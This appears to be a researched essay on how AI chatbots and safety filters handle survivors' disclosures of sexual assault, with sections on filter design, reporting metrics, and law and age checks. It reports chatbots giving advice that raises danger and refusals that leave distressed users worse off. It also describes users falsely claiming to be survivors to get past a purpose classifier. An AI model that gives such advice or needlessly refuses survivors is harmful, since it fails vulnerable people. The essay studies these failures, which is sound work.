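PubMed, the main database of medical research, appears to contain no evaluation of current models on questions from survivors of sexual assault. Bailo, Carsana and colleagues reviewed the wider field in *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (2026) and found 27 relevant sources. Sixteen covered only plans, technical development or testing on old data, and the other eleven went no further than usability studies, interviews or audits. None tested a tool inside a working service with a documented handover to a person. The closest evidence therefore comes from research on stalking, domestic abuse and general distress.

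In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (July 2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues tested how five AI systems answer victims of abuse through technology, such as phone tracking. In September 2025, they sent each system the same 50 questions, taken from victims' posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, and collected 250 replies. Three of the systems were general chatbots, and two, HopeChat and Ruth, were built for survivors of domestic violence. Two coders compared the replies with reference answers and marked advice as damaging if it could increase danger or destroy evidence.

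| System | Damaging advice (95% confidence interval) | Clear steps to follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% (16–40) | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24% (14–37) | 46% |
| Ruth | 20% (11–33) | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% (8–29) | 88% |
| HopeChat | 12% (6–24) | 6% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the systems by safety, and HopeChat's low figure partly reflects how few specific instructions it gave. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth all suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages. That would be ordinary advice after a falling-out with a colleague, but none of them mentioned the risk of renewed contact with the abuser.

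Three coders, two of whom had backgrounds in social work and experience supporting victims, also rated how trauma-informed the replies were. Gemini scored best for empathy, but only 38 per cent of its replies received a 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly 90 per cent of Ruth's received a 1 or 2. When asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental health condition and then addressed the safety concern. HopeChat told one user that an ex-partner might find her new account "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy". Most replies from the five systems gave no specific source of support.

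However, the coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and for some ratings with Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when nearly all the labels are the same.

| What the coders judged | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Support information | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.63 | not reported |
| Voice and choice | 0.36 | not reported |
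| Bias or victim-blaming | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Attention to risk | 0.27 | 0.71 |

The AC1 is high because bias was rare and the coders agreed about the many replies that contained none. The low alpha suggests that they agreed much less about which replies were biased. For voice and choice, no second figure offsets the low agreement. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but if trained people judge a reply's respect for choice so differently, small gaps between chatbots on that measure mean little. An automatic score for it should be treated with even more suspicion.

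Choice is also the hardest principle to apply, as the study by Chang and colleagues shows. They asked seven models, in nine languages, to help a woman write a letter apologising to her boyfriend for refusing to share her location, accepting all the blame and promising to obey. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Some replies contradicted themselves; for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash warned the woman about manipulation and then drafted a letter in which she agreed to share her location.

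Chang and colleagues count declining to write the survivor's letter as part of a protective reply, because the letter would put her self-blame into her own voice. They argue that a human advocate would help her think the request through and leave the decision to her. But she may want the letter because she is afraid of what he will do tonight, and she knows him better than the model does. Refusing would then take a choice away from her, even though the aim is to protect her autonomy. A model could tell her that his behaviour is controlling and that she isn't at fault, then ask what she thinks would happen if she sent nothing. If she still wanted a message to keep the peace, it could write a short one that didn't accept blame. The study scored only what the models wrote, so it can't show which reply would leave her safer.

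Only one of these studies measured whether a conversation changed how people felt. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to an hour with plain GPT-4, an hour with GPT-4 acting as a "supportive listener", or a waiting list. The listener had instructions not to judge, push, ask invasive questions or prompt anyone to recall traumatic memories, which is close to trauma-informed practice. The women rated their anxiety and depression from 0 to 42 (higher is worse) before the chat and a week after it.

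| Group (20 women each) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

When women mentioned feeling depressed, plain GPT-4 replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. The listener also recommended a professional, but offered to keep talking.

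The result suggests that a few sentences of instructions can make a big difference, and that a model without any might leave people worse off. But the trial was very small and tested an old model. The listener group began with the highest average score and the plain GPT-4 group with the lowest, so their averages were likely to move closer together anyway, though that alone wouldn't normally reverse their order. The women mostly discussed work, education and life under the Taliban, and the researchers told them not to disclose sensitive information, so the trial can't show what would happen if someone disclosed a rape.

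Training a model on sympathetic replies may help less than giving it instructions. For *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 short dialogues between invented people with PTSD and a supportive chatbot, and trained eight small models on them. Small models can run on a user's own device, which suits such private conversations. Training improved the models' automatic scores, but when 116 people rated the replies for empathy, the untrained versions won 26 comparisons and the trained ones 22. The researchers suspected that some models had learned to affirm people by formula, and a suggestion to join a support group appeared more than ten times. The raters were members of the American public, and survivors may judge empathy differently.

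### Three objections

**Models may displace human help.** Some of the European women interviewed for *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* would rather talk to a person, who could pick up emotion and complexity that a chatbot might miss. Women in countries with well-funded services tended to see a chatbot as an addition to them, while those without usable services saw it as a solution where nothing else existed. Displacement is therefore a more serious worry where good help is available. There is little evidence for this worry or for the usual reply that a chatbot can lead people to services. Bailo and colleagues found that studies rarely measured whether anyone went on to use those services.

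**Models may sound caring without understanding.** The Afghan trial gives this some support. The supportive listener's instructions made the women rate its responses as much more empathic than plain GPT-4's (12.0 against 7.4), but they felt hardly any better understood (13.0 against 12.9). Yet their distress fell, so perhaps a reply can help without much understanding. This is a reason to use gentle wording, but it doesn't justify letting a survivor believe that the software cares about her.

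**Models may give unsafe advice.** This objection has the strongest evidence. About one in five of the replies Tabassum and colleagues tested contained damaging advice. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts judge answers from four other models, two of them built for survivors of partner violence. Chang and colleagues report that 60 per cent of those answers lacked critical safety warnings. Even a simple referral can be wrong. In a published sample, Falduti and Radu's tool tells a user in Germany to call the police on 112, which is the general European emergency number. The German police have their own number, 110.

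Defenders of chatbots can reply that the alternatives aren't safe either. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging advice in 17 per cent of relevant web pages and 13 per cent of relevant Reddit threads, though these figures, unlike the one for chatbots, exclude irrelevant results. They recommend that models begin with steps a person can undo, and discuss evidence and the abuser's likely reaction before suggesting that anyone block him, reset a phone or remove a tracker. These recommendations are sensible, but the study did not test whether following them makes people safer. Before suggesting what to do about the man, a model that followed them would ask the woman who wrote about Saturday whether she has to see him again.

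## How can filtering and trauma-informed replies work in one system?

Most filters score what a text is about, but a good reply also depends on why the person is writing about it. A police statement and a piece of pornography can describe the same rape. If a service blocks requests by topic before they reach the model, even a well-trained model can't help with the statement.

An input filter limits what better training can achieve, because the model can't answer messages the filter blocks. Suppose the filter blocks 20 per cent of survivors' messages and the model answers 90 per cent of the rest well. Then 72 per cent of all their messages get a good answer. A perfect model would raise this only to 80 per cent, while keeping the same model and halving the share of messages blocked to 10 per cent would raise it to 81 per cent.

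Blocking a message can also make later replies worse. If the service drops the blocked message from the conversation and the survivor then writes, "Was it wrong to tell you?", the model has to answer without the disclosure she is asking about. Egal and Taskin found that every classifier in their audit produces flags meant for blocking, filtering or refusing. They argue that a system makes the problem worse if it recognises a disclosure and then suppresses it.

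### Three messages with similar scores

Suppose three people write to a general chatbot that allows fiction about rape but not explicit rape scenes. A survivor asks for help putting her police statement in order. A novelist asks for a scene in which a woman tells her sister about an assault the week before. A third user asks for an explicit rape scene. The input filter scores their messages at 0.84, 0.78 and 0.81. All scores in this example are invented.

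| Threshold | Survivor (0.84) | Novelist (0.78) | Explicit scene (0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Block | Block | Block |
| 0.80 | Block | Allow | Block |
| 0.82 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| 0.90 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The survivor's message has the highest score, so any threshold that blocks the explicit scene also blocks her message. With a threshold of 0.82, the filter blocks only hers.

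A better design uses the first score only to decide which messages need a closer look:

1. The input filter scores the topic and passes high-scoring messages to a slower model.
2. The slower model reads the conversation and classifies its purpose, such as a personal account, fiction, information or sexual entertainment.
3. The chatbot drafts a reply, with instructions suited to that purpose.
4. An output filter checks the draft for the thing the service prohibits, which here is explicit, sexualised rape. The system then answers, answers in part, or declines and explains why.

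With an output threshold of 0.5, the three requests might turn out like this:

| Request | Likely purpose | Draft's topic score | Draft's score for sexualised rape | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police statement | Personal account (0.93) | 0.88 | 0.06 | Answer in full |
| Scene with the sister | Fiction (0.90) | 0.74 | 0.58 | Leave out an explicit flashback and tell the novelist |
| Explicit scene | Sexual entertainment (0.88) | 0.95 | 0.91 | Decline, explain the limit and offer a non-explicit scene |

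The draft statement has a higher topic score than the survivor's request for it because it describes the rape in more detail. Checking the reply instead of the request therefore won't help her if the output filter also scores topics. The filter has to classify text by how it treats the subject.

Li and Zhan similarly define their filter's task as stopping only harmful requests that get harmful replies. The filter should allow harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refuses, and harmful requests that it answers with a warning or advice. In their plots of one model's internal numbers, harmless and harmful requests formed separate groups at every layer, so telling them apart is fairly easy. Predicting which harmful requests will get a harmful answer is harder, but it matters more to the user.

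Developers can already build part of this design with OpenAI's moderation service. It can return separate scores for a request and its reply, and the developer can review both before showing the user anything. But the developer then pays to generate some replies that nobody sees, and the user has to wait.

The second step is the weakest. Zhang and colleagues found that models often misjudge an author's intention, so a confidence of 0.93 is optimistic. When the purpose is unclear, the system should choose the instructions that would do the least harm if they were wrong. A novelist who gets an unnecessary "I'm sorry that happened" will correct the model and carry on, but a survivor who gets a lecture about explicit content may close the chat. The model can also ask who will read the text, which settles most of the uncertainty without asking the user to justify herself.

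### Disclosures that score low

This design can still miss a disclosure that contains no alarming words. In one of Egal and Taskin's examples, a child asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes.

In an August 2026 test, six consumer chatbots each received five invented messages in which a child disclosed abuse. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised abuse when a child reported that it was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned her own situation in passing. When a child described violence and then took it back, three of the six accepted the retraction. Five messages are too few to rank the chatbots, but the failures suggest that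 letting a disclosure through a filter isn't enough to ensure a good reply.

A more sensitive detector would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints, such as "my dad yelled at me", and Egal and Taskin warn against sending all of these to child-protection services. The answer may be to start with a response that does little harm if the system has misread the child, such as gently asking how her arm got hurt. A mistaken report to the authorities might do a great deal of harm.

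*Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI has routed sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models better able to handle them. Routing changes which model answers instead of preventing an answer. However, a survivor who calmly asks for help with a police statement may show no sign of acute distress, so a router for survivors would also have to recognise disclosures.

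### Detail, warnings and interrupted replies

Once the system decides to help, the survivor should be able to choose how much detail to see. She may want a complete account in the document but only its headings in the chat. Rossi and colleagues describe how Chayn, a survivors' charity, similarly tries to present information in amounts that don't overwhelm people. This setting should let anyone ask for less detail, but it shouldn't raise the service's limit on explicit text.

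There is little evidence that adding content warnings protects people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the available experiments and found that warnings did not change how people felt about distressing material. According to Life in Mind's summary of the meta-analysis, warnings also had no meaningful effect on whether people avoided the material, and they increased distress before people saw it.

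People also tend to view material despite a warning. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning went on to view the material, and said they did so out of curiosity. A warning could still help the rest, but that is a weak reason to put one on every reply about sexual violence.

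The form of a warning may matter more than its presence. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research in which different wording changed people's responses, although the warnings still didn't reduce distress. PTSD UK, in *Trigger warnings*, prefers detailed, optional notes that give people a choice and access to support.

A chatbot can offer that choice more easily than a film or a museum can. Before it displays the finished statement, it could write, "The next part describes the assault. I can show it here, or put it straight into the document." She already knows what the statement describes, so the message helps by letting her choose not to reread it now.

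If a filter stops a reply midway, the service also needs something to put in its place. A notice that "this content may violate our policies" would be a terrible ending to a half-written account of a rape. A better one might read:

> An automatic check stopped this reply. These checks sometimes make mistakes, especially with personal accounts. Your notes are still here, and you can continue from the last complete paragraph or ask for help with another part.

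The notice's wording has to suit all three users in the example, because the system may have misclassified the user. The developer should write the notice in advance and exempt it from the filter. Otherwise the model might generate an apology that mentions the assault, and the filter might block that too. The developer also needs a separate message for technical failures. OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores, and a survivor shouldn't get a policy warning because a server was down.

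### Local help and private conversations

A survivor may need to talk to a person as well as read a document. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to people in distress and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that callers have told British support services that ChatGPT referred them. These accounts are encouraging but anecdotal, and they don't show how many people received a wrong number or gave up after one unanswered call.

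A chatbot should take contact details for support services from a maintained directory, since a number generated from memory may be wrong or out of date. It can ask a survivor which country or region she is in instead of working out her location from her device, which could alarm someone whose partner tracks her. It should also let her decide whom she trusts, because the relative she would normally turn to may be the person who hurt her.

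A survivor's conversation with a chatbot may be less private than she expects. In May 2025, a federal court order in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including deleted and temporary chats. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organisation, warned in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) that survivors might believe such chats were private. It added that general chatbots aren't designed to meet the confidentiality rules that cover advocates, lawyers and health workers in the United States.

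A court can override a company's promise to delete chats, so the surest protection is to store less. To monitor its filter, a company could record the time, the category and the action taken without keeping the survivor's words. If it needs the words to investigate a mistake, it can ask her permission and use suitably trained reviewers. It could also tell her about these limits on her privacy before she starts writing.

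Keeping no record of what people write would prevent a company from looking for risks that, according to OpenAI, become clear only over a long conversation or across several. A company could instead keep a short-lived record within one conversation and require a stronger reason to link it with others.

NNEDV's *Best Practices for Technology Companies Responding to Traumatic Disclosures*, written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, recommends putting the user's consent and safety first if a company contacts the police or other outside authorities. When the user is a child, Egal and Taskin note that telling a parent instead also carries risk, because the parent may be the abuser.

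### OpenAI's warnings about child abuse material

A system that refuses a request can also offer help to the person who made it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced measures intended to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) notes that ChatGPT already blocked requests for material that sexualises children. The main change for people who make these requests is therefore what happens after the block.

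Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that users who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM) get a warning that explains the consequences and directs them to support. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps the specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

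This combination is sensible because someone worried about their own behaviour can still get help while their account is paused. OpenAI consulted child-protection organisations and academics, including a researcher who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Neither news report gives the results of that trial or any figures for ChatGPT, so it is too early to say how many people the warnings deter.

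The same measures could seriously harm an adult who is describing her own childhood abuse. If the classifier wrongly flagged her as someone seeking abuse material, she would receive a warning meant for offenders, be unable to use ChatGPT for a day and lose the conversation, which might contain her only draft. The system should run a second check for disclosures before it sends the warning, and she should be able to appeal and recover what she wrote.

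OpenAI has at least recognised that disclosures need separate attention. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, to produce guidance on how AI systems should respond to them.

### What if someone pretends to be a survivor?

The main objection to this design is that anyone can claim to be a survivor. A user who wants an explicit rape scene might say that reading one would help him recover from an assault, and the system can't check whether this is true.

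Suppose the lie fools the purpose classifier 90 per cent of the time. If that classifier made the final decision, the user would get his scene in nine attempts out of ten. If an output filter also catches 95 per cent of explicit rape scenes, whatever reason the user gives, his chance of success falls to 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the lie doesn't also influence the output filter. The developer could make that influence less likely by leaving out the user's claims about himself and giving the filter only the type of document he requested, such as a police statement, as context for evaluating the draft. Safe completion, Yuan and colleagues' training method, also evaluates the answer rather than the user.

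A user who falsely claims to be a survivor can still get a sympathetic tone and help with a plain account of an assault. He gains little from this, especially if the model uses only details he supplies. Requiring proof to prevent it would burden every survivor. The output check does restrict honest users, because it treats true and false claims alike. A real survivor who wants an explicit scene for her memoir may have to write that passage herself or use a service with different rules.

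Checking the output helps less when the harm depends on facts outside the text. A check can't establish whether a police statement is honest or a false accusation, so investigators still have to test it. It also can't establish whether someone who asks where a violent former partner lives is the victim or the abuser. In either case, a service should withhold a private person's address and direct the user to people who can help with safety planning.

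### Measuring both kinds of failure

Developers could report the share of genuine disclosures that their system blocks, refuses or cuts off, alongside its recall, the share of prohibited text it catches. Both figures should come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Suppose system A catches 96 per cent of prohibited text and stops 18 per cent of disclosures, while system B catches 94 per cent and stops 2 per cent. A has higher recall, but for every 1,000 texts of each kind, B lets through 20 more prohibited texts and stops 160 fewer disclosures.

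Existing tests can hide this difference because many count a refusal as safe. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, point out that a refusal can be another barrier for a young person who was already reluctant to seek help. They interviewed 19 practitioners, including therapists and social workers, who work with young people in vulnerable situations, and showed them real chatbot replies to invented messages. The practitioners identified replies that looked appropriate but could do harm. They preferred replies that clarified the risks, asked about the context and directed the young person to trusted human support.

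A developer would need a fairly large set of disclosures to support a claim of success. If a system handles all *n* test messages correctly, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 30 messages is compatible with failing one survivor in ten, and a developer would need a perfect score on about 300 to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Messages written by a language model aren't enough on their own, because they may not resemble what people write. Survivors could contribute messages voluntarily or be paid to write realistic ones, and developers would have to protect both groups.

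Letting survivors' disclosures through the filter is only the minimum. Developers could also report how often replies to disclosures contain damaging advice, how many of the recommended services still exist, and how often staff read a disclosure without the user's permission. Longer conversations shouldn't count as success, since they may be a sign of dependence.

No developer appears to publish the first pair of figures, and the safety lists that Egal and Taskin audited have no category for how a system handles disclosures of abuse. Our Wave's *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors* describes a survivors' organisation in the early stages of designing a test of how popular chatbots respond to survivors of sexual violence. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* advises AI developers on public reporting, but focuses on the sexual exploitation and abuse of children online.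 *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place for both figures.

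## What do laws and age checks add?

Companies can choose whether their filters let survivors' messages through. Laws limit what companies may choose in five main ways. A criminal ban forbids people to make or supply something. A risk duty requires a service to assess how it might cause harm and to reduce that risk. Age-assurance rules require it to establish who is an adult, notice rules require it to tell users that they are talking to software, and liability allows users to sue. Few of these rules restrict written fiction.

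### Criminal bans mostly concern images

Britain's new Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). A similar offence covers tools that fabricate intimate images of real people. Neither offence applies to a chatbot that writes a sexual story about someone's colleague, because it isn't an image generator, although the colleague may feel just as wronged. One older offence, possessing any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, does cover words.

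British obscenity law can also apply to writing, but prosecutors rarely use it that way. In the best-known recent case, they charged a man over an online story about the rape and murder of the pop group Girls Aloud. They offered no evidence at his trial in 2009, and the court acquitted him.

China has gone further by prosecuting developers. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind the companion app Alien Chat to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for producing obscene material for profit. The material was text from users' conversations with the chatbot. Both appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. If developers can go to prison for what a model writes to a paying adult in private, they have a strong reason to block anything that resembles sexual content, including a survivor's account.

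### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain relies mainly on risk duties. The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to "user-to-user" services, where one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. This definition fits a social network well, but it doesn't fit a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, because there is no other user.

Ofcom enforces the Act, and its *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three ways a chatbot can fall under it. The chatbot can let users share content with one another, search more than one website or database, or publish pornographic images, video or audio. Services that publish such pornography must use "highly effective" age checks, but the Act's definition of the pornography that needs these checks excludes material consisting only of words. A companion chatbot that writes explicit scenes could therefore fall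 outside the Act if it never shows a picture, searches the web or lets users share their chats.

The law may cover a chatbot but not all of its replies. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the main duties apply to chatbot content only if users share it with each other or encounter it through a search. If a man asks a chatbot to write a threat to his former partner, and it does so privately and without searching, those duties don't apply to the reply, even if the same chatbot searches the web to answer his next question.

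Ofcom faced this problem when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people, including children. On 12 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of the social network X, where people had shared the images. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, and the same gap applies equally to text. It was, however, considering a separate investigation into whether xAI's age checks met the rules on pornography. Ofcom (2026) published a further update on the X investigation in October.

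Parliament had by then given ministers a way to close it. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force when the Act became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit the most serious listed offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content, including a text-only chatbot. The regulations can cover services based abroad, exempt some kinds of service and treat others differently. Ministers must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

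The power itself imposes no duties on chatbots, so the government is consulting on how to use it. The consultation opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers intend to close the gap and are asking how, and they propose a new category of AI services regulated by Ofcom. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) promises regulations in 2027. Providers would have a duty to address the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could fine those that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

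The plan is limited to illegal content, so dangerous but lawful text would stay outside it, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out. An ordinary rape scene in a novel and a truthful police statement are both lawful, so the new duties shouldn't require a service to block either. A written threat of rape can be a crime, so the duties could cover a chatbot that helps someone send one.

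In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke says the final Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots. A duty to manage risk suits language models better than a crime based on a single output, because a developer can't guarantee what a model will write but can show that it tested the model, found failures and fixed them.

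Critics object to how much the power leaves to ministers. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reports fears of weaker democratic scrutiny. Both Houses must approve the regulations but can't normally amend them, so they would have to accept or reject the whole set. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that chatbots would need tailored rules, and that these would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive. He seems right about the complexity, since a duty to remove a harmful post, for instance, makes little sense for a reply that only one person has seen.

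A second law passed on the same day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, could affect lawful text too, but only for children. Stephenson Harwood explains that it lets ministers restrict children's access to services or features, for example through age limits or curfews. The government had asked for views on applying such measures to chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. A curfew might prevent a thirteen-year-old from engaging in romantic role-play at night, but it would also stop her from telling a chatbot at 2 a.m. that her stepfather had just abused her.

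On the same day as those figures, 24 November 2026, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on how people in Britain use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites received 44 per cent of British visits to AI companion platforms, compared with 30 per cent worldwide. This doesn't mean that 44 per cent of companion users want sexual chat, because the figure is a share of visits, not users, and users of these sites had shorter sessions and returned less often than users of mixed-purpose companions.

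### Europe, the United States and Australia

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule applies to both written erotica and support conversations, and doesn't restrict the content of either. However, a notice may not be enough, as the confusion over Chayn's Little Window showed.

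The Act also prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. This might cover a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely teenager into sexual chat. But *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the Act is a poor fit for such harm, because some vulnerabilities emerge only during the relationship with the chatbot. A regulator who assessed the product at launch might therefore miss the problem.

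EU legislators also agreed in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. They were mainly concerned with "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, so the ban will matter most for images.

Italy used data-protection law instead. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that the Italian data-protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age verification, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency. Data-protection law can apply to a text-only companion without defining obscenity or deciding which stories are acceptable, but it doesn't establish what the chatbot should write once the company handles the data properly.

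Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

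This still leaves out a good deal of text. It doesn't appear to cover an explicit story that a companion writes for a fifteen-year-old, as long as the companion never suggests that she do anything herself. Mills describes a later bill, SB 300, that would require operators to prevent their products from producing or facilitating sexually explicit material. It had cleared a California Assembly committee by mid-August 2026.

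New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours thereafter, and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mills says Connecticut's SB 5 focuses on protecting minors. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a protocol for users who say they were raped, and most filters also lack one.

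American states can't simply ban the text they dislike, because the First Amendment protects most sexual and violent writing:

- **Sexual text for adults** is protected unless it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work isn't obscene if it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which protects many novels about rape.
- **Violent text** has even stronger protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence like obscenity.
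- **Invented children** are different in law from real ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on realistic images of children who didn't exist. Prosecutors can still bring charges if such material is obscene.
- **Age checks** are easier to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texan law that requires them on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

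These limits apply to governments. OpenAI may refuse to write erotica, or forbid sexual text about fictional children, even where the Constitution would prevent a state from banning it. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The case settled in January 2026, before a higher court could decide. Mills reports five such settlements that month, in lawsuits that alleged explicit messages and encouragement of self-harm. The settlements show that liability can cost a company money, but they set no standard for other companies to follow.

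Australia's rules cover text most directly. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that under its codes and standards, people under 18 should not be able to access sexually explicit chats, even where adults legally can. It also says unlawful child abuse material can include text. The table compares how the main rules treat writing.

| Rule | Written sexual fiction for adults | The same text for minors | Status |
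|---|---|---|---|
| UK age checks for pornography | Not covered | Not covered | In force since July 2025 |
| Planned UK duties for AI services | Covered only if illegal | Covered only if illegal | Regulations promised for 2027 |
| EU notice rule | No limit on content | No limit on content | In force since August 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | No limit on content | Covers text that tells a minor to engage in sexual conduct | In force since January 2026 |
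| New York's companion law | No limit on content | No special limit | In force since November 2025 |
| Australia's codes | Allowed if lawful | Services should prevent access | In force since March 2026 |

### How can a service tell who is an adult?

The simplest kind of age assurance is **declared age**, where the service asks for a date of birth. It costs almost nothing and reveals little about the user, but a child can enter a false one. eSafety examined four AI companion services and found that none had meaningful age checks.

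**Prediction from behaviour** estimates age from how someone uses an account. OpenAI was introducing such a system for ChatGPT in December 2025. It applies the protections for teenagers when it predicts that an account belongs to a minor, or when the prediction is uncertain. Adults can then verify their age.

Age prediction could place many adults in the under-18 version of a service. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, and an age predictor that correctly classifies 90 per cent of the minors but misclassifies 5 per cent of the adults. It would place 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the under-18 version, so a third of the users there would be adults. The other 10,000 minors would get the adult version. Filters have the same base-rate problem.

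Age checks may also misjudge adult survivors more often than other adults. A woman who was abused as a child might write about school, her bedroom and what her stepfather told her to keep secret. A system that looks for signs of youth could easily take these details as evidence that she is fourteen. Nobody appears to have tested this, but developers could, using accounts written by adult volunteers.

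Identity checks compare the user with a document such as a passport, or rely on a bank or phone company that already knows the user's age. Selfie checks are less intrusive because software can estimate age from a face without the person's name, but the estimates are rougher. Character.AI introduced a selfie-based system in early 2026, according to Mills.

Because a face gives only an approximate age, a service can set the pass mark above 18. The table assumes that estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. Real systems may be more or less accurate than this, and may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

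| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds turned away | 30-year-olds turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | Almost none |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |

A pass mark of 25 keeps out nearly every 17-year-old, but almost all 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way, which for many means uploading a document. Young adults who don't have one, or don't want to link it to a conversation about sex, would be treated as children.

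The privacy risks also differ. A predictor has to analyse a user's activity, which a survivor may strongly object to. An identity check links her legal name to her account unless an independent company confirms her age and passes on nothing else, and she may be unable to complete it if her husband keeps her passport. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, raised concerns about efforts to restrict anonymity technologies for both adults and children (FIPR, 2026).

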